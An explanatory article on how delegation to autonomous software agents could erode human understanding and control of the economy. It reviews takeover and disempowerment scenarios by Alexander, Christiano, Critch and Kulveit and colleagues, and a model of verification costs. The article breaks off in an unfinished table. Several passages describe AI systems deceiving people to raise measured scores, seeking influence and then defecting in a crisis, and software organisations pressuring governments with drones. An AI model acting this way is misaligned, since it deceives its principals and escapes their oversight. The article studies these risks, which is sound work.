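# Gradual loss of human understanding in economies run by autonomous software agents

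## Software agents in markets, and what it means to understand them

A software agent is a program that takes economic actions, such as placing orders, setting prices or agreeing terms, without a person approving each one. Traders have used such programs on stock exchanges for decades, and online shops, freight companies and corporate finance departments use them too. Since 2025 technology companies have also sold agents that run on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These agents take an instruction in ordinary language and carry it out over many steps. In economics, an agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. Delegation means giving the agent authority to act for the principal within stated limits.

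As people delegate more to software agents, more of the economy consists of programs dealing with other programs. Goods might still arrive and payments might still clear in an economy that no person could explain, predict or correct. Whether anything like this is happening is mostly a question of evidence, but the evidence is hard to interpret without first deciding what it means to understand an economy, since nobody has ever understood the whole of one.

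### One purchase, four programs

Suppose a customer tells a shopping agent to buy a water filter that fits her jug, for under $40, this week. Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announces tools for this kind of purchase. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), customers will register each agent under its own profile and either approve every purchase or let the agent buy alone within a spending limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Only a customer who sets a limit has delegated the purchase. The agent never sees her card details. PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) reports that Home Depot will admit agents that identify themselves and their customer, while Amazon keeps outside shopping agents off its site. People therefore still decide what to buy, how much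 to spend and which agents may enter the shop, while the software chooses the specific filter, the seller and when to buy.

The rest of the chain is illustrative but ordinary. A manager at the seller decided to price the filter 2% below the cheapest rival's, with a minimum of $24. The pricing program found a rival at $32 and charged $31.36. Operations staff had signed contracts with three carriers and decided to count a late delivery as a $4 loss. The logistics program weighed the carriers' quotes against likely delays and gave the parcel to the second-cheapest carrier. A finance officer had approved a list of permitted investments and a minimum cash balance. That evening the treasury program moved the day's surplus, including the $31.36, into a money-market fund.

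Financial firms seem most reluctant to widen the limits on what agents may do. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey of firms' use of AI by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents. Some 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to have agents executing trades or starting payments within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* story. Older trading algorithms, however, have placed orders in fractions of a second for many years.

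### Rules, learners and language models

The seller's pricing program follows a fixed rule that a person wrote, so anyone who reads the code and has the rival's price can say why the filter costs $31.36. Fixed rules can still be hard to follow when there are tens of thousands of them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) sets out a classification by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who calls this "complexity opacity." A layperson can't understand such a system, but specialists can explain it, and a court can consult them.

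The seller could instead use a program that learns by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A person chooses the permitted prices, a measure of success (usually profit) and how often the program tries a random price, but nobody writes the pricing rule. The program charges a price, records the profit, and adjusts a stored estimate of how well that price does in that situation. Over many thousands of rounds, it comes to charge the price with the highest estimate.

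In the simplest versions, the estimates are stored in a table, and an engineer can look up exactly what the program will charge if the rival charged $32 last time. The table does not show why that price ended up with the highest estimate, which depended on which random trials happened to come early and on what the rivals' programs, perhaps still learning themselves, were charging at the time. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity in neural networks, which is not knowing how the trained network gets from input to output, from learning opacity, which is not knowing how training produced that network. Full access to the learning process does not remove learning opacity. In these terms, the pricing table has plenty of learning opacity but hardly any prediction opacity.

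*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a language-model agent as a language model joined to an ordinary program that keeps it running and on task. The program is as readable as any other code, but the model is harder to understand. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain that training first adjusts hundreds of billions of parameters to predict the next word. Further training then steers the model towards answers that human raters score highly or that fit a set of written principles, and filters and mostly hidden instructions are added on top. They argue that economists can treat the result as an optimiser and still be unsure what it optimises. They compare this to the problem of incomplete contracts, since developers cannot specify a reward that covers every case, just as employers cannot write down every circumstance in advance.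 In one experiment they cite, a model trained to write security holes into code also suggested hiring an assassin to a user with marital troubles, which it had not done before that training.

This ordering, from fixed rule to learned table to language model, ranks programs by how hard their mechanism is to explain, and other criteria can produce a different order. Unlike a table of estimates, a language-model agent can leave a readable trail of messages and answer questions about its purchase. However, the answer may be a plausible story that has little to do with why the agent made the purchase.

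### Four things "understanding" can mean

Someone who understands a pricing program may be able to explain how it works, predict what it will do, work out from records what happened in a past event and why, or tell where to intervene when it goes wrong. A person may have some of these abilities without the others.

Pricing programs can drive a price up even when one always undercuts the other. Suppose a seller of filters has only one rival left, a shop with none in stock. If the shop receives an order, it will buy a filter from the seller and resell it, so its program charges 10% more than the seller does. The seller's program charges 2% less than the shop. Each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.98 × 1.10, or 1.078, so after thirty rounds the filter costs more than nine times what it did at the start.

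The engineer who wrote the seller's rule can recite it, but she can't forecast the price without knowing the rival's rule, and she has no log of the past week. Her first idea for a repair, raising the discount from 2% to 5%, only slows the climb to 4.5% a round. Stopping it would take a discount of more than 9%. A sales clerk has noticed that the price rises by about 8% every few hours and correctly predicts tomorrow's price, but he doesn't know why it is rising, how the rise began or what to do about it. An auditor arrives a month later, when both shops have replaced their software, and works out from time-stamped records that the climb began when the last well-stocked competitor sold out. His reconstruction is sound, but he still doesn't know how the new programs work, what they will charge or what would restrain them. The shop manager knows only that a price ceiling of $45 stops the climb,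 and her only reason for believing it is that ceilings stop most problems of this kind.

Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which language models' choices fit expected-utility maximisation, the textbook account of consistent choice. If this result held up, an economist could predict such an agent's choices without knowing how it works. However, other work they review disputes that the models' preferences are stable. The tests used models from 2025 and earlier, and Hadfield and Koh warn that the findings may not apply to later generations.

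### Local and system-level understanding

Every step of the price spiral could be explained. Each program did what its owner had set it to do, and each owner could have explained the rule. This is local understanding, meaning that someone can explain a given step in a process even if nobody can explain the whole. System-level understanding means that people can explain and roughly predict how the steps behave together. Here it required someone to know both rules and do a simple multiplication. When different users and firms control thousands of agents, there may be no single party with access to the state of the whole system, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. Hadfield and Koh doubt that economists can simply relabel the humans in their existing models as AI, because small differences between how people and agents behave can grow large once everybody is responding to everybody else.

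A person could explain any one purchase made by a shopping agent and still miss a problem in the market as a whole. Shopping agents will sometimes misjudge what the people they buy for want. Prices still reflect what people want if the market is large enough that no one customer moves the price much, and if the mistakes are independent and average out to zero. If the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, or if a third party manipulates them, the mistakes no longer cancel and prices may stop carrying the information they used to carry.

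Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that market prices reflect knowledge that no single person has, and nobody then could have fully explained the price of a loaf of bread. An economist might therefore object that there is no system-level understanding to lose. But people did have a partial understanding, and that seems the right baseline for comparison. They could ask the person behind most prices, and economists could roughly model the system because its parts were human beings, whose habits they had long studied. Software agents can weaken both of these sources of understanding.

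Local understanding already appears thin inside some firms. In the British survey, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from outside suppliers, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. The suppliers may still be able to explain the systems. The figures are rough, since about a hundred firms answered and they assessed themselves.

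### Where opacity comes from

The remedy for a program's opacity depends on its cause. Jenna Burrell's widely used 2016 classification, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) summarises, lists three causes: deliberate concealment, the observer's lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between optimisation in very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Burrell was classifying individual machine-learning systems. For markets, it is more useful to distinguish secrecy, speed, volume and the form of a learned model, because these require different remedies.

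An investigator with all the code, all the logs and several years to read them would no longer be hindered by secrecy or speed. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that real-time human oversight will often be impossible. They offer as a warning the 2010 flash crash, a very fast, deep price fall that largely reversed within minutes. But an investigator can replay a recording at any pace. Volume would take longer to overcome. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that a person competent to understand a machine in principle may fail in practice because it has too many connections to go through. The same is true of a billion trades, even when each one is simple. Sampling, better tools and more staff all help with this problem.

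*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) calls the opacity of learned models structural, because even full access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, may not reveal what caused a particular output. According to the paper, most explanation techniques produce a justification for the output afterwards without retracing how the model reached it.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that scholars overstate this. They argue that much of the opacity in software that makes decisions about people, such as loan or job applicants, is deliberate. Companies cite trade secrecy or the risk that applicants will game the system, and these justifications can hide bias or poor design. Even with the most inscrutable model, a company could publish the characteristics of its training data, its main design choices and its error rates for different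 groups. This conflicts with the structural view less than it appears to, because error rates help outsiders predict a system and may show them where to intervene, but don't explain how the system works.

### Understanding, control and income

People can lose their understanding of a system and still control it. The shop manager controlled the price of the filter without knowing how the program set it, and a customer can limit her agent to spending $50 without knowing how it works. A small merchant, on the other hand, may understand how a marketplace ranks his goods but have no say in the ranking. Income is separate from both understanding and control. The owner of an index fund collects dividends from companies she could not name, while a dispatcher can lose his job to a routing program even if he wrote all its rules.

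Goods can even be cheaper when understanding is worse. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Dai and Koh in which agents' systematic mistakes change demand in a way that leads sellers to lower their prices. Consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes.

Still, one loss can lead to another. A limit works only as long as somebody knows roughly what it is for. If the filter's cost rises to $50 and the $45 ceiling stays in place, the program sells at a loss, and a manager who never understood the program may be slow to see why. In a larger operation, the people who could do the work by hand eventually leave. The company can still switch the program off, but doing so would stop work it depends on.

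Income is at risk once principals can no longer check whether an agent's output or action is what they wanted. Ely and Szentes model the most extreme case, which Hadfield and Koh also describe. In the model, machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves, and "mutant" machines tend to proliferate faster than one for one. If nobody can perfectly distinguish the mutants from sound machines, the mutants take over in every stable equilibrium, all economic activity becomes machines making machines, and human consumption falls to zero. This happens without anyone seizing anything, and the machines don't need the legal power to own property. The model is a proof about a stylised economy, so it doesn't establish how likely such machines are, but it shows that a failure to check can be enough to ruin people.

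Loss of income can also lead to loss of understanding, because when firms stop paying people to trade, set prices or dispatch parcels, fewer people learn how these activities work. Gradual disempowerment is the claim that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without a sudden takeover. Arguments about it rely on several of these causal routes operating at once.

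## Scenarios in which people lose track of the economy

Nobody has yet seen people lose their understanding of a whole economy, so the case that it could happen rests largely on scenarios. These start with companies much like today's, in which software takes over one job after another, and they give a reason for each step. The four most influential date from 2016 to 2025. In nearly every scenario, people lose understanding without any machine trying to seize power. The scenarios differ on where understanding fails and why, so a remedy for one may not work for another.

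### A battery company without people

The earliest of these scenarios appears in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor hopes to improve the human race, the workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a mother who wants a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but the people involved have other goals.

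In one scenario, a battery company replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program that runs the business. A fund run by an algorithm buys its shares. Its batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other companies of the same kind. Once every company is automated, automated banks lend to companies that sell to one another and keep opening mines and building factories. Economic statistics still show growth, but hardly any of it benefits people.

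The argument mainly assumes that each replacement is profitable for the company that makes it, and that human purposes enter the economy through the people whom companies employ, pay and serve. Competition drives every step, and the argument doesn't require any program to seek power. Alexander says little about understanding itself, but in his story, it becomes harder to tell whom a firm serves as more companies stand between it and the nearest human customer. He gives the real example of a plan to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, where traders could exploit the time that signals take to cross the Atlantic, and he isn't sure whose needs that meets.

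He also gives the obvious counter-argument. The first companies had to sell to humans, because there was nobody else to sell to. The next could sell to companies that sold to humans, and so on. Humans also funded the first companies, so they should be the stockholders of last resort however many funds own other funds, though he adds "is this right?" On this view, a company that serves no human purpose can arise only if somebody pays to create it, and hardly anybody has a reason to.

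The remaining possibility is an accident, and Alexander describes two. In the first, two companies form a closed loop. One uses steel to make mining robots, which it sells for money or cheap steel. The other uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or cheap robots. Once they trade with each other, neither needs a human customer, and they could go on filling the universe with steel and robots. Alexander does not know whether anything as complicated as a real economy could form such a loop. The two companies would also need land, ore and energy. Unless they already owned these, they would have to keep earning money from someone outside the loop.

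The other accident is drift, in which small mismatches between companies' aims add up. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a mining firm from the nearest human, and each layer's aims differ slightly from those of the layer it serves. The mining firm's aims could end up having almost nothing to do with the human's. A rough geometric model, which is not in the essay, treats each company's aim as a direction that is 5 degrees away from its customer's. If every turn goes the same way, the eighteenth company's aim is at right angles to what people want. If the turns are independent and there are very many directions to turn in, they partly cancel, and even the hundredth company is off by only about 47 degrees. A shared bias therefore does far more damage than independent errors of the same size, as it also does when shopping agents misjudge what their customers want.

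Customers would also push back. A battery maker that gets the wrong steel will buy its steel elsewhere, and this pressure exists at every layer. Mismatches could build up over a hundred layers only if customers didn't notice them.

### Getting what can be measured

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason why customers might not notice. Part I of his *What failure looks like* (2019) starts by contrasting two tasks. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice can't do this, because success can't be measured quickly. She has to understand what she is doing and why it would help. Raising an investor's wealth on paper differs in the same way from increasing his real control over resources, as does reducing reported crime from preventing crime.

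Machine learning works by trial and error on a huge scale, so it will improve performance on measurable goals much faster than on goals that are hard to measure. People will therefore give the software measurable substitutes for what they want, such as profit instead of value to customers. The substitutes work for a while, but as the optimisation gets stronger, companies find they can raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who try to do some good with their money end up with advisers who only convince them that they have done so.

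In Christiano's scenario, people notice some of the problems, improve the measures that the system optimises and forbid the worst abuses. Understanding fails when the system becomes too complicated for people to find its faults by reasoning. They then rely on trial and error for repairs as well, which again requires a measure. After that, nobody can judge independently whether things are going well. People may never agree that something has gone wrong, because they do get richer for a time and the system optimises for the appearance of prosperity, among other things. The process begins with measurement and continues because a country that slowed it would fall behind its competitors economically and militarily.

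In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano listed reasons why such a world would be hard to follow. The AI systems would have seen far more data about their fields than any person, and they would be fast and numerous. He added that people who deploy an AI system today often have to understand it quite well, and that software may take over this work too. This seems important because deployment is one of the ways people learn how a business works. The manager who decided to price a water filter 2% below the cheapest rival had to think about rivals and costs, which a manager can avoid by asking an agent to choose and install a pricing program.

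The software in Part I of the essay deceives people only because deception improves the score, and it does not seek power for its own sake. The systems in Part II do seek influence. They behave well while that gains them more of it, then stop cooperating during a crisis such as a war or a cyberattack. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* (2020) compares both parts with the economic theory of delegation, in which an agent can often extract a "rent", a gain at its principal's expense. The theory is consistent with AI agents taking some rents in both parts. But it deals with the size of the rents, not with what the agents do with their wealth afterwards, so it cannot be used to test the violent ending of Part II.

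The most doubtful premise in Part I is that people will fall behind in repairing misleading measures. Auditors and regulators have dealt with such measures for a long time, and honest AI advisers could help them. Christiano accepts that repairs will work at first, but he gives no way to estimate for how long.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies trade mostly with each other. It begins with "management assistant" software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work, and companies that limit its use lose business. The most automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything.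 Together they form a production web that needs nothing from outside. The web sells people many cheap goods, which makes it very hard to convince a court that it does any harm. Eventually it uses up or ruins things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In one scenario, companies run by software agents find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Regulators can see how much the companies produce but not how they do it. Even the directors can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it.

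The lost paper trail is unconvincing as a forecast, because many digital currencies keep a public ledger of every transfer and a government can demand records in any currency. But Critch's argument doesn't depend on it. In another version, the banks automate too and stay in the chain, and governments require detailed reports on what the companies spend and how the spending will benefit society. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, and the stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. This version leaves plenty of records, but they don't show what the companies are aiming for, because the companies' real objectives are large networks of trained parameters. Governments that do become alarmed would by then lose too much by acting.

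Another version automates the engineers before the managers and ends the same way. Critch uses this repeated outcome to introduce the idea of a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust if it tends to continue when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic if it matters little who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up. Different people may lead at different times. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind.

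In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Faster producers displace slower ones, whoever they are, so closing or reforming a single company changes little. Critch therefore wants to ease the pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other, in addition to making each AI system safe. He thinks some processes of this type would protect people, and he endorses a proposal for one in which regulators compete to find solutions to AI risks.

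The slow versions need no agent that seeks power. In the fastest version, decentralised autonomous organisations, which are companies that exist only as software, reshape the economy in little more than a year. They run news sites that release information strategically, give homeowners cars and yachts so that they won't support regulation, and send armed drones to pressure heads of state to comply. These actions are hard to describe as anything other than seeking power, so the fast version is poor support for the claim that the structure of competition is enough on its own.

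All the scenarios assume that the economy quickly adopts whatever is most efficient. One reviewer praised Critch's post but found this assumption unconvincing, because big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. Evidence from British financial firms so far supports this objection, since few of them expect to let agents execute trades or start payments within a year. But a year is a short time, and the pressure Critch describes would grow only as competitors gave in to it.

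### Where an obedient company would go wrong

Christiano raised a more basic difficulty in the comments under the post. AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues what its principal wants. He pointed out that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could. He asked at what point such a company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If food and oxygen ran short, it should work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. He thought the story relied on an unstated assumption that each company's software was misaligned, and that it wrongly presented competition as the cause of the outcome.

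Critch described a scenario in which a company has an automated chief executive. At first it meets regularly with the board, and the directors correct it. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to act without them, even though it may warn them that its decisions will then match their wishes less well. Every company's board would like all boards to stop giving up oversight this way, but they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. The software obeys its board throughout. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and he argued that tiny shortfalls matter if there are enough of them, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

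In this answer, the directors knowingly give up the meetings where they find out what the company is doing, in exchange for speed. People lose their understanding for this reason, rather than because the software is too complicated.

Christiano replied that a program which keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment, and that the remedy is to fix the program. He also doubted that competition was strong enough to leave the directors no choice, because looking after humans costs so little. He estimated that an investor who saves 95% of her income, when the average investor saves 99%, would lose only about half her share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. The loss is smaller, about a third, if wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved.

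However, the result depends heavily on how much people save. Christiano put the world's current savings rate at 25%. Under the same simple assumption, if people kept saving 25% while machines saved nearly everything, people would become ten times richer as the economy grew ten-thousandfold, and their share of it would shrink to a thousandth of what it had been. Christiano noted that taxes could change this a great deal, since they usually move wealth from high savers to low savers.

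Carl Shulman observed that a handful of governments control most of the AI industry and have regulated companies and invaded countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. He found it hard to believe that they would fail to stop the production web if their own AI systems warned them honestly. Another commenter gave a simpler answer to Christiano's question. Companies try to raise their share price, which isn't the same as benefiting shareholders. A shareholder may breathe the company's pollution, be locked in as its customer, or own shares in a rival it destroys. This is probably the best answer anybody gave, but it also applies to companies run by people, so it explains why automation might make an old problem worse but not why it would create a new one.

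A third commenter suggested that the two men disagreed mostly about how much time and effort the meetings would take. If a small team can check the automated executive in a couple of days, the main problem is a competitive environment in which even a couple of days is too long. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the software, the problem is the software itself. Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how the effort needed for checking changes as the software improves, which can't be determined from a story.

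### Growing richer and losing influence

The most systematic of the scenarios is the work of Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument covers culture and the state as well, but the economic part can stand alone. It has four steps:

- The economy serves people fairly well at present because it needs them, both as workers and as customers.
- AI will be able to do nearly all cognitive work better or more cheaply than people.
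- Companies that hold on to human labour and human decisions will lose to companies that don't.
- People will then lose both their wages and their influence over what the economy produces.

People steer the economy mostly as a side effect of working and shopping, though they sometimes do it on purpose, through strikes, boycotts and donations. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for more than a century. A customer can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn their living by supplying it, and she can afford it because somebody pays her to work.

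Kulveit and colleagues describe several incentives besides competition. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must pay social security contributions and observe minimum wages, and few comparable rules apply to software. People stop learning a skill, and companies stop teaching it, as soon as they expect a machine to take over. This last incentive is the most direct threat to understanding, because expertise could start to disappear well before the software is good enough to replace it.

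"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay wealthy, and may even become wealthier, but their share of economic influence keeps shrinking. An example is a saver whose wealth grows tenfold while the economy grows ten-thousandfold. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs although the economy looks rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making goods for customers with so little to spend. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss, since GDP would rise and human owners might still receive income from their shares. Wages could also mislead, because in the paper's simplified model they rise during the first part of the transition and collapse before automation is complete.

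People lose understanding of the economy at two points in this account. Early on, they can't supervise AI labour because there is too much of it and it works too fast. Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano for this claim. Much later, markets become so quick and complicated that people can no longer make informed decisions or regulate them, and Kulveit and colleagues compare humanity to cattle on an industrial farm. Between these points, people's incomes fall, which could happen even if they understood why nobody wanted to hire them. Better explanations would therefore do less to prevent this scenario than to prevent Christiano's. The scenario also doesn't require coordinated power-seeking by AI systems.

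The steadiness of the labour share also counts against the argument. Electricity and computers transformed work without greatly reducing labour's share, because people moved into jobs that the machines couldn't do. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on its second step, that AI will leave no such jobs. Kulveit and colleagues support this step by citing the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who argue that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks, whereas AI could compete with people in almost all cognitive work.

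### A coherent path and a likely one

A good scenario can show a coherent path from the present economy to one that people no longer understand, in which somebody has a reason to take each step and there is no villain or sudden leap in technology. Such a scenario answers people who think this outcome is impossible unless somebody builds a malicious machine. Researchers can also use it to decide what to look for, such as the cost of checking an automated executive.

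A scenario can't show that the path it describes is likely. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 17%, and every extra detail lowers it. Christiano himself writes that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. Alexander doesn't expect his ascended economy to happen, because he thinks superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before anybody could build an economy around it.

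Critch would reply that the details don't matter, since many different stories lead to the same outcome. He would be partly right, because a broad class of paths can be far more likely than any one of them. But he varied only who automates first and what the banks do. All his stories assume competitive pressure and quick adoption of efficient methods, and adding more versions gives no extra support to those assumptions. The other scenarios don't supply independent support either, since Critch cites Alexander, and Kulveit and colleagues cite both Alexander and Christiano.

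Critch's own estimates show how loosely a probability is connected to a scenario. In the 2021 comments, he gave a chance of at least 10% to a race between cultures that ends in human extinction this century. Critch (2024), in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, put the chance of extinction from losing control of early artificial general intelligence at 35%. He added a further 50% for extinction after people gradually cede control of the Earth, most likely as automated industries become able to sustain an economy without humans. He expects 80% of that 50% to fall between 2030 and 2040 and writes the product as 44%, although it is 40%. The error hardly matters, because nobody could have derived the 50% from the production web, and the figure reflects how worried one well-informed person is.

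### Nobody ever understood the economy

One objection to all four scenarios is that people can't lose an understanding they never had. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) describes the knowledge an economy runs on as scattered facts about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people worldwide use less of it. Very few of them know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin, and it makes no difference to them. Hayek calls this a marvel and says that people guided by prices usually don't know why they are doing what they do.

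Read (1958), in *I, Pencil*, argues that nobody on Earth knows how to make an ordinary pencil. Its cedar comes from California and Oregon, its graphite comes from Ceylon, and its eraser is made partly from rapeseed oil. The people who supply these materials need lumber camps, ships and lighthouses. The president of the pencil company knows only a tiny part of the process, and some of the people who contribute have never seen a pencil. Bowles (2022), in *Frederick Hayek's economy of knowledge*, links Hayek's work to Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system, whose overall behavior may be hard to work out even for someone who knows all the parts and how they interact.

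Ignorance of how the whole economy works therefore isn't new, and in Hayek's view the price system is valuable because it lets people manage with so little knowledge. Delegating decisions to software might only extend this pattern. Hayek quotes the philosopher Alfred Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances as people become able to do more things without thinking about them. He wants to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts, and a program connected to every shelf in a warehouse may have more accurate information about those facts than the manager.

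People usually reply that someone once understood each link, even if nobody understood the chain, and that others could question, dismiss or persuade that person. This is true of many links, but some of these three powers are harder to replace than others.

Being able to question people is only a limited advantage in understanding an economy. A logger can explain how he fells a cedar, but he can't explain the price of pencils. Software can also answer questions, and an investigator with the right records can rerun a program under slightly different conditions, which she can't do with a trader. People are easier to question in one way, because the questioner has roughly the same kind of mind and can guess at their motives. But people, like language models, may invent reasons after the fact.

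Software may be easier to dismiss than an employee. A company can replace a program without notice or severance pay, at least until it depends on the program too much to tolerate the interruption.

Persuasion is different because it can lead people to act for reasons unrelated to their jobs or to prices. A miner who learns that the mine is poisoning a river can object, leak the documents or refuse to work. When many people can do this, it limits what a company can get away with. Designers could build software that objects, but they would have to decide in advance what it should object to, and its owner might switch the objections off. The reply to Hayek is therefore strongest where it concerns people's ability to refuse, which is more a matter of control than of understanding.

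Hayek's own argument suggests another reply. Prices make ignorance fairly harmless because they carry information from people about what they want. Hayek describes the economic problem as using resources well "for ends whose relative importance only these individuals know". In Read's essay, the millions of skills that go into a pencil come together in response to human needs and desires. If automated companies with aims of their own did most of the spending, prices could still coordinate production very efficiently, but around those aims. Hayek gives good reasons to think that an economy can work without anybody understanding it. Whether it would keep working for people depends on where the demand comes from, which was the question behind Alexander's loop of steel and robots.

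### The mortgage securities of 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 suggests that having people at every link may not provide enough understanding. Lenders in the United States made home loans and sold them to banks. The banks pooled thousands of loans and sold claims on the payments, some of which took the first losses and so protected the others. Banks then pooled the riskier claims from many different pools and divided them up again. Rating agencies gave much of the result their highest grade, largely because they assumed in their models that borrowers in different parts of the country would not default together. When house prices fell across the country, borrowers did default together. Banks no longer knew which other banks were sound and became reluctant to lend to them.

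People ran all of this, with some help from computers, and most links had somebody who understood them. Loan officers knew that they were lending to people who had shown no proof of income, and analysts knew what the rating models assumed. Others could have questioned them but mostly didn't, and fees gave everyone involved a reason to carry on. People's knowledge of the separate links didn't add up to an understanding of the whole system. Even without AI, the episode resembles Part I of Christiano's scenario, because a rating was a measurable substitute for safety and bankers learned to design securities that would get the rating.

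People could understand the securities, however. A few investors read the loan documents, concluded that the securities would fail and made fortunes by betting against them. There were also people to question afterwards, and a commission that Congress had set up interviewed hundreds of witnesses and published its account in January 2011. Four of its ten members disputed the majority's explanation of the causes. Congress passed a large reform of financial regulation in July 2010, without waiting for the commission's account.

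People failed to predict the 2008 crisis and never fully agreed on an explanation, but they could still reconstruct much of what had happened and change the rules. If the scenarios are right, an automated economy would put both abilities at risk. Reconstruction may be at less risk, because software can log every offer and calculation, so investigators wouldn't have to rely on bankers' memories or on testimony shaped by their lawyers. Changing the rules might be harder. The 2010 reform passed because voters had lost their homes and jobs in the crisis, and because governments could still restrain the banks without losing their services. In relative disempowerment, voters keep getting richer and have little to complain about, and in the production web, governments would have to fight a civil war to shut the companies down.

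## Why human checking could fall behind

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about how much effort it would take to check an automated chief executive. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a formal model around the effort of verification, which here means checking whether an agent's output or action is what its principal wanted. They argue that computing power keeps making it cheaper to have software do a job, while checking the job takes experienced people, whose time is limited. If they are right, more and more of the economy's work will go unchecked.

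### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model lines up all the tasks in an economy from the easiest to automate to the hardest, and gives each one a number i between 0 and 1. In the simple version, the cost of automating a task is

c_A(i) = i / K_C

where K_C stands for computing power together with the knowledge that makes it useful. Doubling K_C halves the cost of automating every task. The cost of verifying a task is

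c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

where w is the reviewer's wage, t(i) is the feedback delay and S is the reviewer's experience. The feedback delay is the time it takes for the quality of the work to become clear, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a new company. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell how something will turn out without waiting.

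Suppose a reviewer earns $60 an hour, her experience counts as 1 in Catalini and colleagues' formula for the cost of checking, and she can find any fault in a contract by reading it for six minutes. Checking the contract then costs $6. If a fault shows up only after 1,000 hours, the formula gives $60,000, even though she doesn't spend all that time working. Catalini and colleagues reason that she remains responsible for the outcome until it is known, and they price that responsibility as if it were working time. This probably exaggerates the cost of long delays, since an insurer would charge for the risk of a loss and not for the hours that pass.

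A firm automates a task if the cost of automating it, c_A, is below the wage it would otherwise pay. It can afford to check the task if the cost of checking, c_H, is below its verification budget B, the most it is willing to spend on checking. The share of all tasks that meet the first condition is m_A, and the share that meet the second is m_H. The difference, Δm = m_A − m_H, is the "measurability gap". The verifiable share, s_v, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions.

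The gap between the share of tasks software can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check can understate how much work could go unchecked. For example, an economy might have 100 equally important tasks, of which software can do 60 cheaply and people can afford to check 50, with 30 in both groups. The gap is 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, but firms can automate 30 tasks that they can't afford to check. If people learned to check another 20 tasks that only humans can do, the gap would fall to −0.1, but those 30 tasks would still go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this. They use the gap as a rough gauge of pressure and measure unverified work by m_A − s_v, the share of tasks software can do cheaply minus the share that people can also afford to check, which is 0.3 in both cases.

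### Why a firm would skip the check

The two tests divide work into four zones. The last column continues the example of 100 tasks.

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to check? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
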